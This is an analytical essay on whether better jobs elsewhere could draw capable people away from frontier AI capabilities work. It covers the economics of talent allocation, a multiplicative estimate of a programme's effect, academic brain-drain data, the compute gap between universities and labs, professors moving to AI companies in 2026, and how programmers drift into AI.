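# Career options that draw capable people away from AI capabilities work

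## The idea, and what must be true for it to work

Capabilities work is research and engineering whose main effect is to make the most advanced AI systems more powerful. Most of it happens at frontier labs, the companies that train these systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The labs compete for a limited pool of able programmers, mathematicians and scientists, most of whom could do well at something else. Some people who want AI development to slow down have therefore asked whether better jobs elsewhere would keep some of them out of capabilities work. Others have no special fear of AI but think one industry takes too large a share of the available talent.

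The proposal's main appeal is that it needs no law or treaty. A university, charity or investor can create the jobs and see who comes. But this also makes success easy to misjudge. A programme can fill every place with excellent people and have no effect on AI development if none of them would have worked on AI anyway.

### What counts as capabilities work

Some kinds of work clearly count as capabilities work. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a career guide from the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, ranks scaling highest, meaning training larger models on more data with more computing power. Better architectures, algorithms and data may also matter a good deal. The guide ranks fine-tuning and applications lower, on the grounds that they contribute less to the performance of the next generation of models. That ranking comes from an August 2024 revision and is now dated. Labs now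 get much of their progress from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward after its first long pass over text, so an engineer who works on "post-training" may today be close to the centre of capabilities work.

Building products on existing models is a different job from capabilities work. *AI Capabilities vs. AI Products* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of an app that counts calories from photographs of meals. Its makers take a finished model from a supplier and write instructions for it in English. Safety research, which is also distinct from capabilities work, aims to make AI systems behave as their makers intend, or to detect when they do not.

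In practice, it can be hard to tell which jobs count as capabilities work. In *Request*, a short post on the same forum, Soares (2023) asked people who were pushing the frontier "directly and purposefully for its own sake" to stop. (Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI.) A reader who was struggling to get a job in AI safety replied that working on GPT-5 as a research scientist at OpenAI was clearly ruled out, but asked about other jobs. These were front-end work at OpenAI, meaning building the pages and buttons that users see; infrastructure work at a strong company some way behind the leaders, such as Cohere; work at a hedge fund that invests in AI; work at a firm that trains no models of its own but generates profit for OpenAI; and ordinary engineering at Google. The answer was to work on applications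 of existing AI, stay off the frontier, and do no front-end or infrastructure work for a company that is advancing capabilities.

That answer draws the line by employer as well as by task. A person may build an app on OpenAI's model but may not build OpenAI's own app, though the two jobs can be nearly identical and both bring OpenAI money. 80,000 Hours supports the advice against lab jobs by arguing that the great majority of roles at frontier labs, including design and marketing, speed up AI by making the company more successful. The same reasoning applies to the outside firm, because its fees go to the lab and its success pushes competitors to look for stronger models. *AI Capabilities vs. AI Products* lists both worries, along with the reply that if models become a commodity with many suppliers, little of the money will end up paying for research. Read strictly, the advice might also rule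 out the Google engineer's job, since Google trains frontier models, and it doesn't settle whether the hedge fund job is acceptable.

The line between capabilities and safety is just as hard to draw. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Most researchers regard this as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots far more useful, and 80,000 Hours grants that it has arguably sped up the whole field. In the thread under Soares's post, one commenter argued that nobody can cleanly separate the two kinds of research, because a tool for seeing inside a model is also a debugging tool. Another asked for a single major advance that work on such tools had decisively influenced, and proposed settling the question by measuring how much a technique changes general performance and how much it changes a safety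 score. Hyena Hierarchy, a paper on a model design for handling longer texts, was offered as an example because it cites interpretability research from Anthropic, but a citation doesn't show decisive influence. Measurement seems the better way to judge a single project, though it would miss the slower effect of a better-behaved model attracting customers and investment.

These disputes matter less than they might for judging career options, because jobs contribute to capabilities work to different degrees. A designer at OpenAI does no capabilities work in the strict sense but helps earn the money that funds it. Drawing the designer away takes something from capabilities work, but much less than drawing away the person who runs the training.

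### Where the idea came from

An older version of the idea concerns the choice of a degree. In *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, Tomasik applied a principle that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had put forward in 2012, that we should favour intellectual progress that reduces risk over progress that increases it. He considered whether to encourage a cousin to study physics and philosophy or electrical engineering, and thought the principle pointed slightly towards physics and philosophy. He also warned that if most of society grew more careful while the people chasing fast breakthroughs kept their pace, the careful people would have less chance of shaping the result.

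In 2021 a LessWrong contributor listed reasons why someone might try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. The list grew to about forty entries, including salary, prestige, an interesting problem and the company of other people in the field, as well as immortality, bringing back the dead and building AGI before a rival does. The contributor then asked whether somebody could meet these needs in another way, by paying highly capable people not to work on AGI, distracting them with another absorbing puzzle, or even paying them to raise children.

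Rival jobs can satisfy only some of the motives on the list. A trading firm can offer a high salary, and a physics department can offer hard problems and clever colleagues, but neither can offer immortality or a say in what AGI does once it exists. The first person to reply said the reason they heard most often was a future without scarcity, which a rival employer can't offer either. They also said that a common motive may matter little if the people who hold it contribute little to progress, a point that recurs in every case.

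*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argued more broadly that slowing AI deserved serious thought. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, complained that people who feared extinction from AI would spend fifteen years trying to design a safe superintelligence but dismiss slowing down as too ambitious. Her idea of slowing included moving people and funds from more dangerous AI research to other projects. Among the means she listed were persuading researchers to stop and negotiating with, or paying, those who remained unpersuaded. She pointed out that societies already hold back technologies with real economic value, such as human cloning and geoengineering. She guessed that some intervention would probably be good, but said she could go either way and insisted only that people should think about it.

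Much of the essay deals with the objection that whoever slows down hands victory to someone worse. Grace replies with a small game. Two players each have ten units to lose, and building AI costs one unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything. If they survive and only one of them built, the builder takes the other's ten. The expected results are:

| | Other player builds | Other player holds back |
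|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

In Grace's model, each player's best choice depends on the chance of disaster. Below 45%, building AI is better whatever the other player does, as in an arms race. Above 90%, holding back is better whatever the other does. In between, each player does best by copying the other. Grace made up the payoffs, so these thresholds don't apply outside the model, but the pattern does carry over to careers. Whether it helps to draw people out of one lab depends on how dangerous AI is and on whether that lab's rivals are losing people too.

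One commenter on the essay came closest to offering a plan. The commenter had come to believe that a small number of people drive much of the progress in a field, and that publicly identifying dangerous technologies can speed up their development. The commenter suggested using private knowledge to identify especially productive researchers and recruiting them into laboratories where they would work on something less dangerous.

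### When pay and social value part company

Economists had studied the general problem thirty years earlier, without considering AI. A job's pay does not necessarily match its social value, which is the benefit or harm the job brings to everyone, including people not directly involved in it.

Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship*, argued that every society has ambitious and inventive people, and that the "rules of the game", meaning the rewards on offer, largely decide whether they create wealth or capture what others have created. A Roman of rank could honourably grow rich from land, lending or public office, but not from industry or commerce, which fell largely to freed slaves. Cicero, reputedly an honest governor, finished his term in Cilicia with a legitimate profit of 2.2 million sesterces, more than three times the yearly income he once said was enough for a life of luxury. Baumol counted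 disgrace as well as money among the rules. He concluded that policy can redirect talent more easily than it can create it. He also cautioned that when the rules change, the people who take up the newly favoured activity may not be the same people who leave the old one, which recruiters should note.

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991), in *The Allocation of Talent*, put a similar idea into a model. A worker of ability *A* earns *wA*, where *w* is the wage, so twice the ability brings twice the pay. An entrepreneur of ability *A* who hires *H* units of labour earns

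*sAF(H) − wH*

where *s* is the general state of technology and *F* turns labour into output. Doubling *A* doubles the revenue and leaves the wage bill alone, so profit more than doubles. The ablest people therefore go wherever they can spread their advantage over the largest scale and keep most of the proceeds. Frontier labs fit the description rather well: one person's improvement to a training method goes into a model that millions of people use.

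In the model, talented people also cluster in the same industry. When there are two industries, the best and second-best person both choose the one with more room to expand, although the second-best would add more by leading the other. This is a reason to spread talent across industries even if AI poses no danger. Murphy and colleagues also note that an industry can attract able people simply because the alternatives treat them badly, which suggests that improving the alternatives could draw some of them away.

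Murphy and colleagues' evidence is weaker than their theory. They compared 91 countries by the share of college students in engineering and in law. An extra ten percentage points in engineering went with about half a percentage point more growth a year between 1970 and 1985. The same increase in law went with 0.3 points less, though that result was not statistically significant. When they controlled for investment, schooling, government spending and political upheaval, the link between engineering and growth disappeared in the full sample. Among the 55 countries with larger student populations, a smaller link remained but fell just short of significance, while the negative link with law became significant. They warned against treating the simple correlations as cause and effect.

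That study is awkward to apply to AI because it treats engineering as a good use of talent, and AI research would fall in the same category. It explains how pay can pull talent to the wrong place, but gives no reason to think that an AI lab is the wrong place. That judgement has to rest on the risks of AI or on the neglect of other fields. *Reward structures and the allocation of talent*, a later paper on the same question, adds that relative rewards depend partly on where talent has already gone, so a society can get stuck with a bad allocation. If AI works the same way, a few departures would change little, but a large shift might sustain itself.

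### Who wants fewer people in capabilities work

Soares does, for now, though he thinks humanity should build AGI eventually. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon quit in September after three years of research into training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and urged other lab researchers to reconsider keeping their heads down.

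Most insiders who share the worry have asked for something other than help leaving. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, while still working there. The usual explanation is that no company can credibly slow down alone without losing ground to less careful rivals, so the labs want government-backed guidance (Fortune, 2026). A career programme that drew staff from one lab but not from its rivals would create the same problem.

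Others do not want a slowdown at all. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026 that "we can't pause" because China would not. A commenter under Soares's request reversed his charge, calling it antisocial not to advance AI because delay prolongs misery that a powerful technology could end. And some people who take the risks seriously still want careful people working inside the labs. 80,000 Hours advises against work whose primary effect is to speed up AI, but it allows exceptions and thinks that an unusually responsible company might be worth strengthening. By contrast, *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises engineers never to work at a frontier lab.

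### The arithmetic

Suppose that fewer people in capabilities work would be a good thing. How much a given career option achieves then depends on four quantities:

**Effect = people who accept × share who would otherwise do capabilities work × share not replaced × contribution of each**

The second quantity concerns the counterfactual, or what a person would have done had the option not existed. The third reflects replaceability, or how well an employer can replace someone who leaves. Because the quantities multiply, a very low value for any one of them makes the product low, even if the others are high.

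In an invented example, one programme recruits 1,000 graduates, 10% of whom would have gone into capabilities work, and the labs replace half of those. It removes 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 50 researchers. A second programme recruits 100 people directly from a lab, 90% of whom would have stayed in capabilities work, and the lab again replaces half of those. It removes 100 × 0.90 × 0.5 = 45. The second programme uses about two places for each researcher removed, compared with twenty for the first. If people already at a lab contribute twice as much as new graduates would have, removing 45 of them is equivalent to removing 90 graduates, and the smaller programme has nearly twice the effect of the larger one.

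But the smaller programme has to outbid a frontier lab for every recruit, while the larger one may pay ordinary graduate salaries, so a comparison by cost could easily favour the larger one. The 10% figure is also much less certain than the 90%. An employer can check whether somebody works at a lab, but a 22-year-old often doesn't know what they would have done otherwise, and nobody else can observe it. If the true share were 2%, the first programme would remove ten people.

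The offer itself can change the share. A reader of Soares's post proposed that safety organisations hire on a massive scale to keep talent out of capabilities research. Another replied that this would reward people for heading towards capabilities research, and said that conversations had made this a concrete worry. Labs may also stop needing people to replace those who are drawn away. According to Axios, OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and a lab that can fill a junior position with software loses less when another employer recruits its junior staff.

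Drawing someone away from capabilities work may also achieve very little if they displace another able person who then takes it up. *AI Capabilities vs. AI Products* describes a chain in which one founder takes the calorie-counting market, the person who would have built that app builds a fitness coach instead, the person who would have built the fitness coach moves to software for middle management, and the person who would have written that software takes a senior post at OpenAI. The post also gives a reply, that such chains take years and that the beaten founder more likely goes back to ordinary programming. This seems largely right in a field where anyone can start a company. It is weaker where the number of jobs is fixed, because each recruit then takes a job that another able person would have held, and that person now needs work. An option that creates new jobs avoids this problem.

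## University research: few places, and companies that pay more

Universities seem the natural place to create such jobs because they already offer some of what attracts people to AI, along with some freedom to choose what to work on. But few people who start out in university research ever get a permanent post, and in fields close to AI, companies recruit researchers at every career stage.

### Getting in

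In most sciences, a permanent post comes after a doctorate, one or more temporary postdoctoral jobs, and a faculty search with many candidates for each place. The new professor then has to win a large grant to run a laboratory. Economics has added a stage before the doctorate. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Wang, 2025) describes graduates who spend several years as research assistants, for less than a finance or technology company would pay them, in the hope of a recommendation letter good enough to get them into a doctoral programme.

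Wang models admission as a contest for a fixed number of places. If AI tools improve every applicant's work, universities still admit the same number of people, and a strong application gives an applicant less of an advantage. Similarly, if a charity coached talented graduates to apply for doctorates, they would mostly displace other applicants. More people can enter university research only if somebody pays for more places.

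Universities have added some places in AI. *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025) reports that 4,854 people earned AI-related doctorates in mathematics and computer science at US universities in 2022, about 20% more than in 2014. At the University of Chicago, applications for doctoral places in computer science rose by about 12% in a few years, and the department came under pressure to hire professors so that it could admit more students. A student may spend up to seven years living on about $40,000 a year.

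*Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) reports that several universities, including some with large endowments, announced cuts to biomedical doctoral admissions in 2025. Foreign students' interest in US graduate programmes of all kinds fell by more than 40% in the first weeks of that year.

Places become scarcer after the doctorate. Azoulay and colleagues used a list of 2,466 US biomedical laboratories with 13,240 doctoral students and postdocs, or more than five for each laboratory head. If the number of laboratories stays the same, trainees spend ten years in them as doctoral students and postdocs, and heads stay for thirty, then about sixteen trainees pass through for every headship that falls vacant. Both durations are guesses, but no plausible pair would let most trainees become heads.

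New heads are also less likely than before to win their first grant. At the National Cancer Institute, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), success rates fell in 2025 from roughly one applicant in ten to one in twenty-five. Someone who tried six times, with the same independent chance each time, would have a 47% chance of at least one grant at the old rate and 22% at the new one. Part of the cause was a new requirement that agencies pay out multi-year grants in one lump sum instead of year by year. A five-year grant of $500,000 a year would then use up $2.5 million of the first year's budget, leaving less for other applicants. The NIH's total spending had largely caught up by the end of the financial year, but the agency had funded about 3,500 fewer grants than its yearly average over the previous decade.

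### What young scientists said they would do

Azoulay and colleagues were studying how laboratories manage their work when the cuts began, so they already had a list of young scientists who had not been chosen for their views on science policy. In a short survey in March 2025, they asked these scientists how likely they were to stay in academia, how likely they were to stay in the United States, and how satisfied they were with having taken a science doctorate. Respondents answered each question twice, once for the present and once for six months earlier.

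The survey received complete answers from 916 people at 134 institutions, a response rate the researchers put at 8.3%. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than recalled feeling that way six months before. The share likely to stay in the country fell by 21 points, and satisfaction with the doctorate fell by 16.

The respondents had reason to worry. In the first months of 2025 the government terminated or froze nearly $3 billion in grants from the NIH and the National Science Foundation, affecting about 3,800 projects. In February the NIH proposed capping its payments towards universities' overheads at 15%, which would cut funding for a typical research university by about 17%. Courts blocked that cap, and many other changes were still only proposals when the survey went out, so the answers reflect uncertainty as well as actual losses. The fall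 in the number of new grants became clear only later in the year, and a survey taken then might have found more pessimism.

It might also have found that people had got used to the situation. Azoulay and colleagues call stated intentions a leading indicator, and they acknowledge that earlier warnings of a crisis in American science have not always come true. The "before" figures also depend on respondents' memory. The researchers could compare 262 respondents' recalled answers with telephone interviews from before the end of 2024, but those interviews covered satisfaction with the doctorate, not plans to stay in academia. The people angriest about the cuts may also have been the most likely to reply.

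The larger gap for AI is that nobody asked the respondents where they would go. A biologist who gives up on universities may join a drug company or a hospital, neither of which does capabilities work. Other researchers stay in academia but move abroad. The Associated Press's *‘I don’t think here is our home anymore’* (2026) reports that people who earned physics doctorates in 2025 left the United States at the highest rate in thirty years. The White House replied that the president was ending waste and funding "real science".

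Foreign governments have used the cuts to recruit researchers. Slashdot's *Canada Hires 48 Scholars Away From Top US Universities* (2026) reports that Canada is bringing 64 researchers to its universities, 48 of them from US institutions, with more than $364 million of public money, or about $5.7 million per researcher. So a government can create senior university posts quickly. But Canada mostly moved people between universities, and there is little reason to think many of them would otherwise have gone to an AI company.

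### Who leaves for industry

The best evidence on departures within AI comes from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States between 2001 and 2021. Most earlier studies tracked people through their publications, which works badly because researchers who join companies publish much less and become hard to track. This study instead linked published papers to US Census Bureau employment records, which give each person's employer and quarterly earnings and cover more than 95% of private-sector employment.

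A paper lists an author's name and institution, but not their date of birth or home address. The researchers therefore looked for people with the right name living within 50 miles of the institution, matched the institution to the Census Bureau's register of businesses, and kept the person whose job records showed they worked there within two years of the paper. This method identified 63% of paper-author pairs. They counted someone as an AI researcher if the field they had published in most was AI or a closely related one, such as computer vision, data science or mathematical optimisation.

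By 2019, 68% of these researchers worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001. "Industry" here means any employer outside higher education, including hospitals, and researchers over 45 who left universities often went into health care. The group is much wider than the staff of frontier labs. In the second decade of the data, only 45% of the AI researchers in US industry had been born in the United States, so a rival job open only to citizens would exclude many of them.

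The pay gap opened at the top. These are annual earnings at the threshold of the top 1%, in 2015 dollars:

| | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Universities | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Gap | $294,000 | about $1.5 million |

The industry figures leave out unexercised stock options and gains on shares, so the true pay gap was probably wider. Average university pay for AI researchers fell by 22% after inflation, though Akcigit and colleagues think this mainly reflects a growing number of students and part-time teachers in the sample.

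Most people who leave are far below the top 1%. Three years after moving, researchers who had gone from a university to industry earned 63% more than similar researchers who had moved between universities. For scientists in general, the difference was 23%. A 63% rise is large, but a determined employer could match it, unlike a fivefold rise.

Young researchers leave most often. The share of academic AI researchers who moved to industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% through the 2010s and early 2020s. Among those under 40, it rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. At that rate, half of a group would leave within ten years. Anyone with a published paper counts as a researcher in these figures, so a student who finishes a doctorate and takes a company job counts as a departure. People with permanent posts probably leave less often. About 70% of those who moved were still in industry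 five years later.

The most cited young researchers seem especially likely to leave for industry. Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025) built a model from nearly seven million papers. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports their finding that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The two groups differ in both career stage and citations, so the comparison can't show how much either matters alone.

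Young researchers' moves to large, established firms rose by 46% after 2017, while their moves to other firms stayed flat. That was the year Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Akcigit and colleagues defined an established firm as one with at least 1,000 employees that was at least 20 years old. Google, founded in 1998, reached that age in 2018, so part of the rise may come from Google being reclassified. OpenAI and Anthropic were too young to count as established, and the data end a year before ChatGPT came out.

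The researchers compared people who moved to industry between 2004 and 2018 with people of the same age and field who changed universities. Because both groups had chosen to move, the comparison removes some of the difference between people who tend to move and people who tend to stay. Three years after the move, those in industry wrote about 65% fewer papers and obtained 530% more patents. The percentage increase in patents is so large because few of them had held patents before. Their chance of obtaining one in a given year rose by only six percentage points.

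Papers and patents are poor measures of capabilities work, because an engineer who finds a better way to train a model may neither publish nor patent it. People who stay at universities can still do company research. Between 2017 and 2021, 11.5% of academic AI researchers held a second job, up from 9.9% in the earlier years, and these figures miss most consulting.

### Why compute matters as well as pay

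A university that matched a company's salary would still lose some people because it could not match the company's computing power. A researcher who wants to know how the largest AI models behave has to train them, or at least run them and examine their internals. At a university, that can mean applying for money, buying equipment, hiring an engineer and waiting for a turn on a shared machine.

Universities have far less to spend on computing than large technology companies. *Building the AI-Forward Research University* (Kothari, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest commitment to academic computing in US history, $457 million over ten years for a centre at the University of Texas at Austin, and notes that one big technology company now spends as much in weeks. Sanders and Schneier expected Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta to spend $650 billion on AI in 2026, an average of about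 $445 million per company per day. Much of that buys data centres that serve customers, so the comparison exaggerates what an individual researcher gains by moving to a company, but even a small fraction of it is far more than any university could spend.

The best-resourced work has moved to companies. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reports in *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026) that university laboratories built about 65% of large machine-learning models on their own in the early 2010s and fewer than 10% in the 2020s. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who joined Google DeepMind, said she needed the data, compute and budget that safety research on the most advanced models requires.

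Compute may also explain why people don't come back. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said professors would ideally spend time in industry and then return to teach what they have learned, but he now expects most colleagues on leave at AI labs to stay there. He said that if he had the industry's resources, he would find it very hard to go back to working with poorly equipped graduate students. His remarks come from a report in The Information, a technology news site, which 张 summarised in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*.

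Some people think good research can be done with less hardware. The Harvard Crimson's *'Hyped Just About Right'* reports that in 2024 Harvard's Kempner Institute was running experiments on how models change as they grow and take in more data. Such experiments may need only tens or hundreds of specialised AI chips. The institute's Porter cited them as a contribution a university could make without training the largest models, but she also thought the results might inform how corporate labs build theirs. If so, a university that used more compute to keep its researchers could still help the companies that wanted to hire them.

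### The professors who moved in 2026

The best-known departure of the year was that of Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto. In July, he won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics for people under 40, for his part in proving the André-Oort conjecture. Minutes later, he announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division (Tiku, 2026, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*).

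BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* describes him as leaving the university, while Tiku writes that he is on leave. Ten days after the award, he gave an interview on the podcast Theories of Everything. The notes to that interview also describe the move as temporary, and say he was grieving when he made it.

A university could probably have offered him little. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes him as fiercely driven to win, though he had tried not to become obsessed with the medal, which he had now won. According to BetaKit, he considers AI safety the most important issue of our time. A better-paid chair in number theory would not have addressed that concern, but an independent post in safety research might have, if it had come with access to advanced models. He joined a frontier lab, but not to do capabilities work.

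Tiku reports that AI companies have also hired economists to study the economic effects of AI. Anthropic hired Chad Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, and Google hired Alexander Imas of the University of Chicago. All three are on leave from their universities. The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026) reports that Sarah Soule, who runs Stanford's business school, said the labs attract faculty with their compute and data as well as the prospect of lucrative share offerings.

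Other moves are closer to capabilities work. 张 lists the computer scientists Sanmi Koyejo and Bo Li, who both joined Meta in July, and Rahul Jain, who went to Google DeepMind on sabbatical in March. Koyejo joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs. One of his doctoral students at Stanford had developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model, and Jain had worked on reinforcement learning for small open models. Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college, worries that such departures will weaken Western open models against Chinese ones.

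A figure of more than 80 professors at AI companies has also circulated. It comes from a rough count by The Atlantic, which 爱范儿 cites as at least 80 current or former professors at four leading companies. The count includes people who left their universities years ago, so it doesn't measure one year's losses. It is also small beside the roughly 18,000 AI researchers whom Akcigit and colleagues found in US industry in the decade to 2021. If a few exceptional people drive much of the progress, 80 professors could still make a serious difference, but only those who do capabilities work would count, and Anthropic has recruited philosophers and economists as well as physicists.

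Universities make these moves easier by granting leave, since a professor who can return in two years risks little by trying a lab. Ending the practice would deter some professors from leaving but push others to resign. If Gonzalez is right that most will not return anyway, universities are holding posts open that they could give to someone else. Anasse Bari of New York University told Sternlicht that companies now pay millions for full-time commitment and that fewer people split their time between a university and a company, but other professors had seen no change.

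### What could keep people

Sanders and Schneier argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that universities should stop trying to compete on pay. Technology companies were by then making extraordinary offers, including a reported $250 million to one startup founder. Sanders and Schneier object to the idea that a lone genius is worth any price, citing studies in which papers by larger teams have more influence. Their essay makes three proposals, and its full text is on the blog Schneier on Security under the title *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*.

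First, they want universities to build AI for the public. Their example is Apertus, a language model from two Swiss technical universities and the national supercomputing centre, which have published its code, data and development method. Apertus is meant to be trustworthy enough for businesses and public offices, to respect data licences and to handle local European languages. It does not compete with frontier models. A project like this could appeal to people who enjoy building models but dislike the companies that build the largest ones. It would also teach its staff how to train a language model, a skill those companies look for.

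Their second proposal is for universities to share pay more equally by raising student stipends and postdoc salaries and limiting the growth of pay for prominent professors. This would send money to the age group that leaves most often, but it would do little to counter the largest offers. Henry Hoffman, who chairs computer science at the University of Chicago, told Sternlicht about a student with no professional experience who left the doctoral programme for a "high six-figure" job at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. No plausible increase on $40,000 would have kept that student. Limiting professors' pay would also widen the gap between university and company pay for the people companies most want. According to the theory of Murphy and colleagues, these people already gain the most from working where they can apply their ability on the largest scale.

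The third proposal is to compete on things other than money, such as intellectual freedom, recognition and public service. Universities would count public engagement, free software and advice to governments towards promotion, and would protect researchers from corporate and political pressure. Sanders and Schneier cite research finding that companies that let their scientists publish could hire them for about 20% less than companies that did not.

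That figure allows a rough calculation. A professor who earns $100,000 could earn $163,000 in industry, given the typical gain that Akcigit and colleagues found. If the company forbids publication, and the professor values the freedom to publish at 20% of the salary, the offer is worth about $130,000 to them, which removes roughly half the gain. But Sternlicht also reports that company researchers can earn up to five times the average professor's $155,000, or $775,000. After the same 20% deduction, that offer is still worth four times the university salary. Freedom to publish might therefore tip the decision for many ordinary researchers, but would rarely do so for those with the largest offers.

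One reader of Schneier's blog disputed the idea that universities are more collegial than companies. The reader had found little cooperation between research groups at an elite US university and much more at a large industrial laboratory, and suspected that competition for tenure was the reason. The reader also thought people leave because the most innovative work in many fields now happens in companies. Universities could improve cooperation more easily than they could bring that work back.

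Some academics have turned the companies down on principle. In September 2026 Bharat Chandar, of Stanford, and Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas, published *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*. They worry that knowledge of AI is collecting in what they call the "Silicon Tower". Lab researchers use models months ahead of anything public, and the median OpenAI researcher's AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days' work for each day of human labour. Chandar and Frazier argue that as professors and students leave for the labs, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build.

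Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, declared in May that he would never work for a large technology company. He told Tiku that the possibility of such a job can narrow what researchers study and recommend, and that most people on his old floor at MIT had some thought of working at Anthropic in the future. Brad Carson, a former university president who now chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic, said that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers would not let them publish. Universities can therefore offer an independence that companies often can't. But this matters most to people who study AI policy, few of whom would have done capabilities work. A public promise like Casper's costs a university nothing, but it will mainly attract people already inclined to stay.

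### Whether more posts would keep people or train recruits

A university post employs one researcher, who usually trains others, so any plan to expand university AI research has to account for the students as well as the professors. In 2011, about 41% of new AI PhDs went to industry and about 41% to academia. By 2022, 70.7% went to industry and 20% to academia, according to Stanford figures quoted by 爱范儿.

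Sternlicht reports that Johns Hopkins University is spending $2 billion over five years on an institute for data science and AI, with 750 doctoral students and more than 100 new professors. If the institute keeps 750 students enrolled and each takes seven years to finish, about 107 will graduate each year. If 70% of those graduates join companies, that is 75 people a year, and in less than two years the institute would have sent companies more people than it employs as professors.

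Some of those 75 would have joined a company at 22 if they had not taken a doctorate. The institute delays their move to a company, and the value of that delay depends on the period one cares about. Someone who spends the first seven years of a 35-year career as a student has 28 left, so the companies end up better off if the doctorate raises yearly output by more than a quarter. But someone who thinks the next seven years will decide how AI turns out would count every student as out of capabilities work for all the time that matters, unless the student leaves early for a job like the one at ByteDance or does research that feeds into the companies' models.

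The new professorships are a better prospect for drawing people away from capabilities work. Hopkins received hundreds of applications for its posts, so an additional post goes to someone who wanted an academic job and may well have ended up in industry without one. That means a high share of the people hired would otherwise have done capabilities work. Restoring lost posts in biomedicine would keep many people in science, but few of them were heading for an AI company.

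University AI posts can still advance capabilities, because academics publish their work and companies read it. 张 notes that open papers help other researchers train and deploy models more efficiently as well as more safely. A professor who joins a lab and stops publishing may speed up that lab while giving its rivals less to use, so keeping the same professor at a university could even speed up the field as a whole. This risk depends heavily on the subject, and is lower for a post in making models harder to misuse than for one in training them more cheaply.

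Fields further from AI avoid the problem of publication, but AI companies still recruit from them. Tomasik thought physics and philosophy were slightly safer choices for his cousin than electrical engineering. OpenAI now hires people who worked on black holes, string theory and pure mathematics, and Anthropic hires philosophers. A doctorate in theoretical physics may now be one of the better routes into a frontier lab, particularly for someone whose postdoc ends without a permanent job.

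Universities could lower that risk by creating more permanent research posts that don't involve training doctoral students, and fewer temporary ones. A physicist with a secure job has less reason to answer a recruiter, and one without students isn't training graduates whom companies could recruit. The obstacle is funding, because university budgets, as Akcigit and colleagues describe them, depend on teaching and grants. A post without students therefore needs a long-term grant or a donor to replace the tuition fees. Some funders have found it simpler to pay for such jobs at institutes outside universities.

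## Programming: how a general skill leads into AI

Programmers can join AI companies without a doctorate. Frontier labs employ them to prepare data, keep thousands of chips working together and turn finished models into products. They can learn much of this in ordinary software jobs, so they may end up close to capabilities work without having planned to do AI research.

### The steps from ordinary software to AI

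A student might learn to code because it pays well and is useful almost anywhere. She might then take a computing degree, perhaps with a course or two in machine learning, and look for a first job writing code. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) reports that, before GitHub launched a business version of its AI coding assistant, Copilot, in January 2023, 72% of junior technical hires at the 5,414 multinational companies studied went into code-heavy roles.

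When she looks for a second job, many advertisements mention AI. Fortune reports that more than 47% of US software postings on the job site Indeed mentioned it in April 2026, and The Decoder puts the British figure at 46.7% in late June. The employer may only want her to use a coding assistant, but the mention gives her a reason to learn more about AI.

The work can then gradually become more technical. She starts by sending requests to another company's model and showing its answers to customers. Some of the answers are wrong, so she writes tests to measure how often. If better instructions don't help, she may train an open model further on her employer's data, which means learning to prepare data and run training jobs. By then she has some of the experience a frontier lab wants, although she has worked only on products, not capabilities.

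A programmer can move into AI through an internal transfer. At Google, for example, an engineer could move from an ordinary product to a team that trains models. Internal moves seem to be holding up better than outside hiring. Raymond and Dillon found that after companies adopted Copilot, they hired about 13% fewer outsiders into experienced software engineering roles, while the number of these roles they filled internally stayed the same.

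Some programmers go into AI because it is the problem they most want to work on. In *All Roads Lead to Rome*, Jang (2022) described how he chose between jobs in machine learning. Startups applying it to ordinary products offered him easy improvements and a chance to lead a team, but he was more interested in "solving AGI" than in customers' problems. He thought healthcare companies could change the world, but expected them to take ten years to adopt even the simplest techniques. He also gave up a plan to found a data-management company after speaking to potential customers, because he couldn't get excited about their needs. He joined a humanoid robot company that hoped to reach AGI in twenty years. This is one person's account, but it suggests that a useful job on a dull problem will not tempt everyone, whatever it pays.

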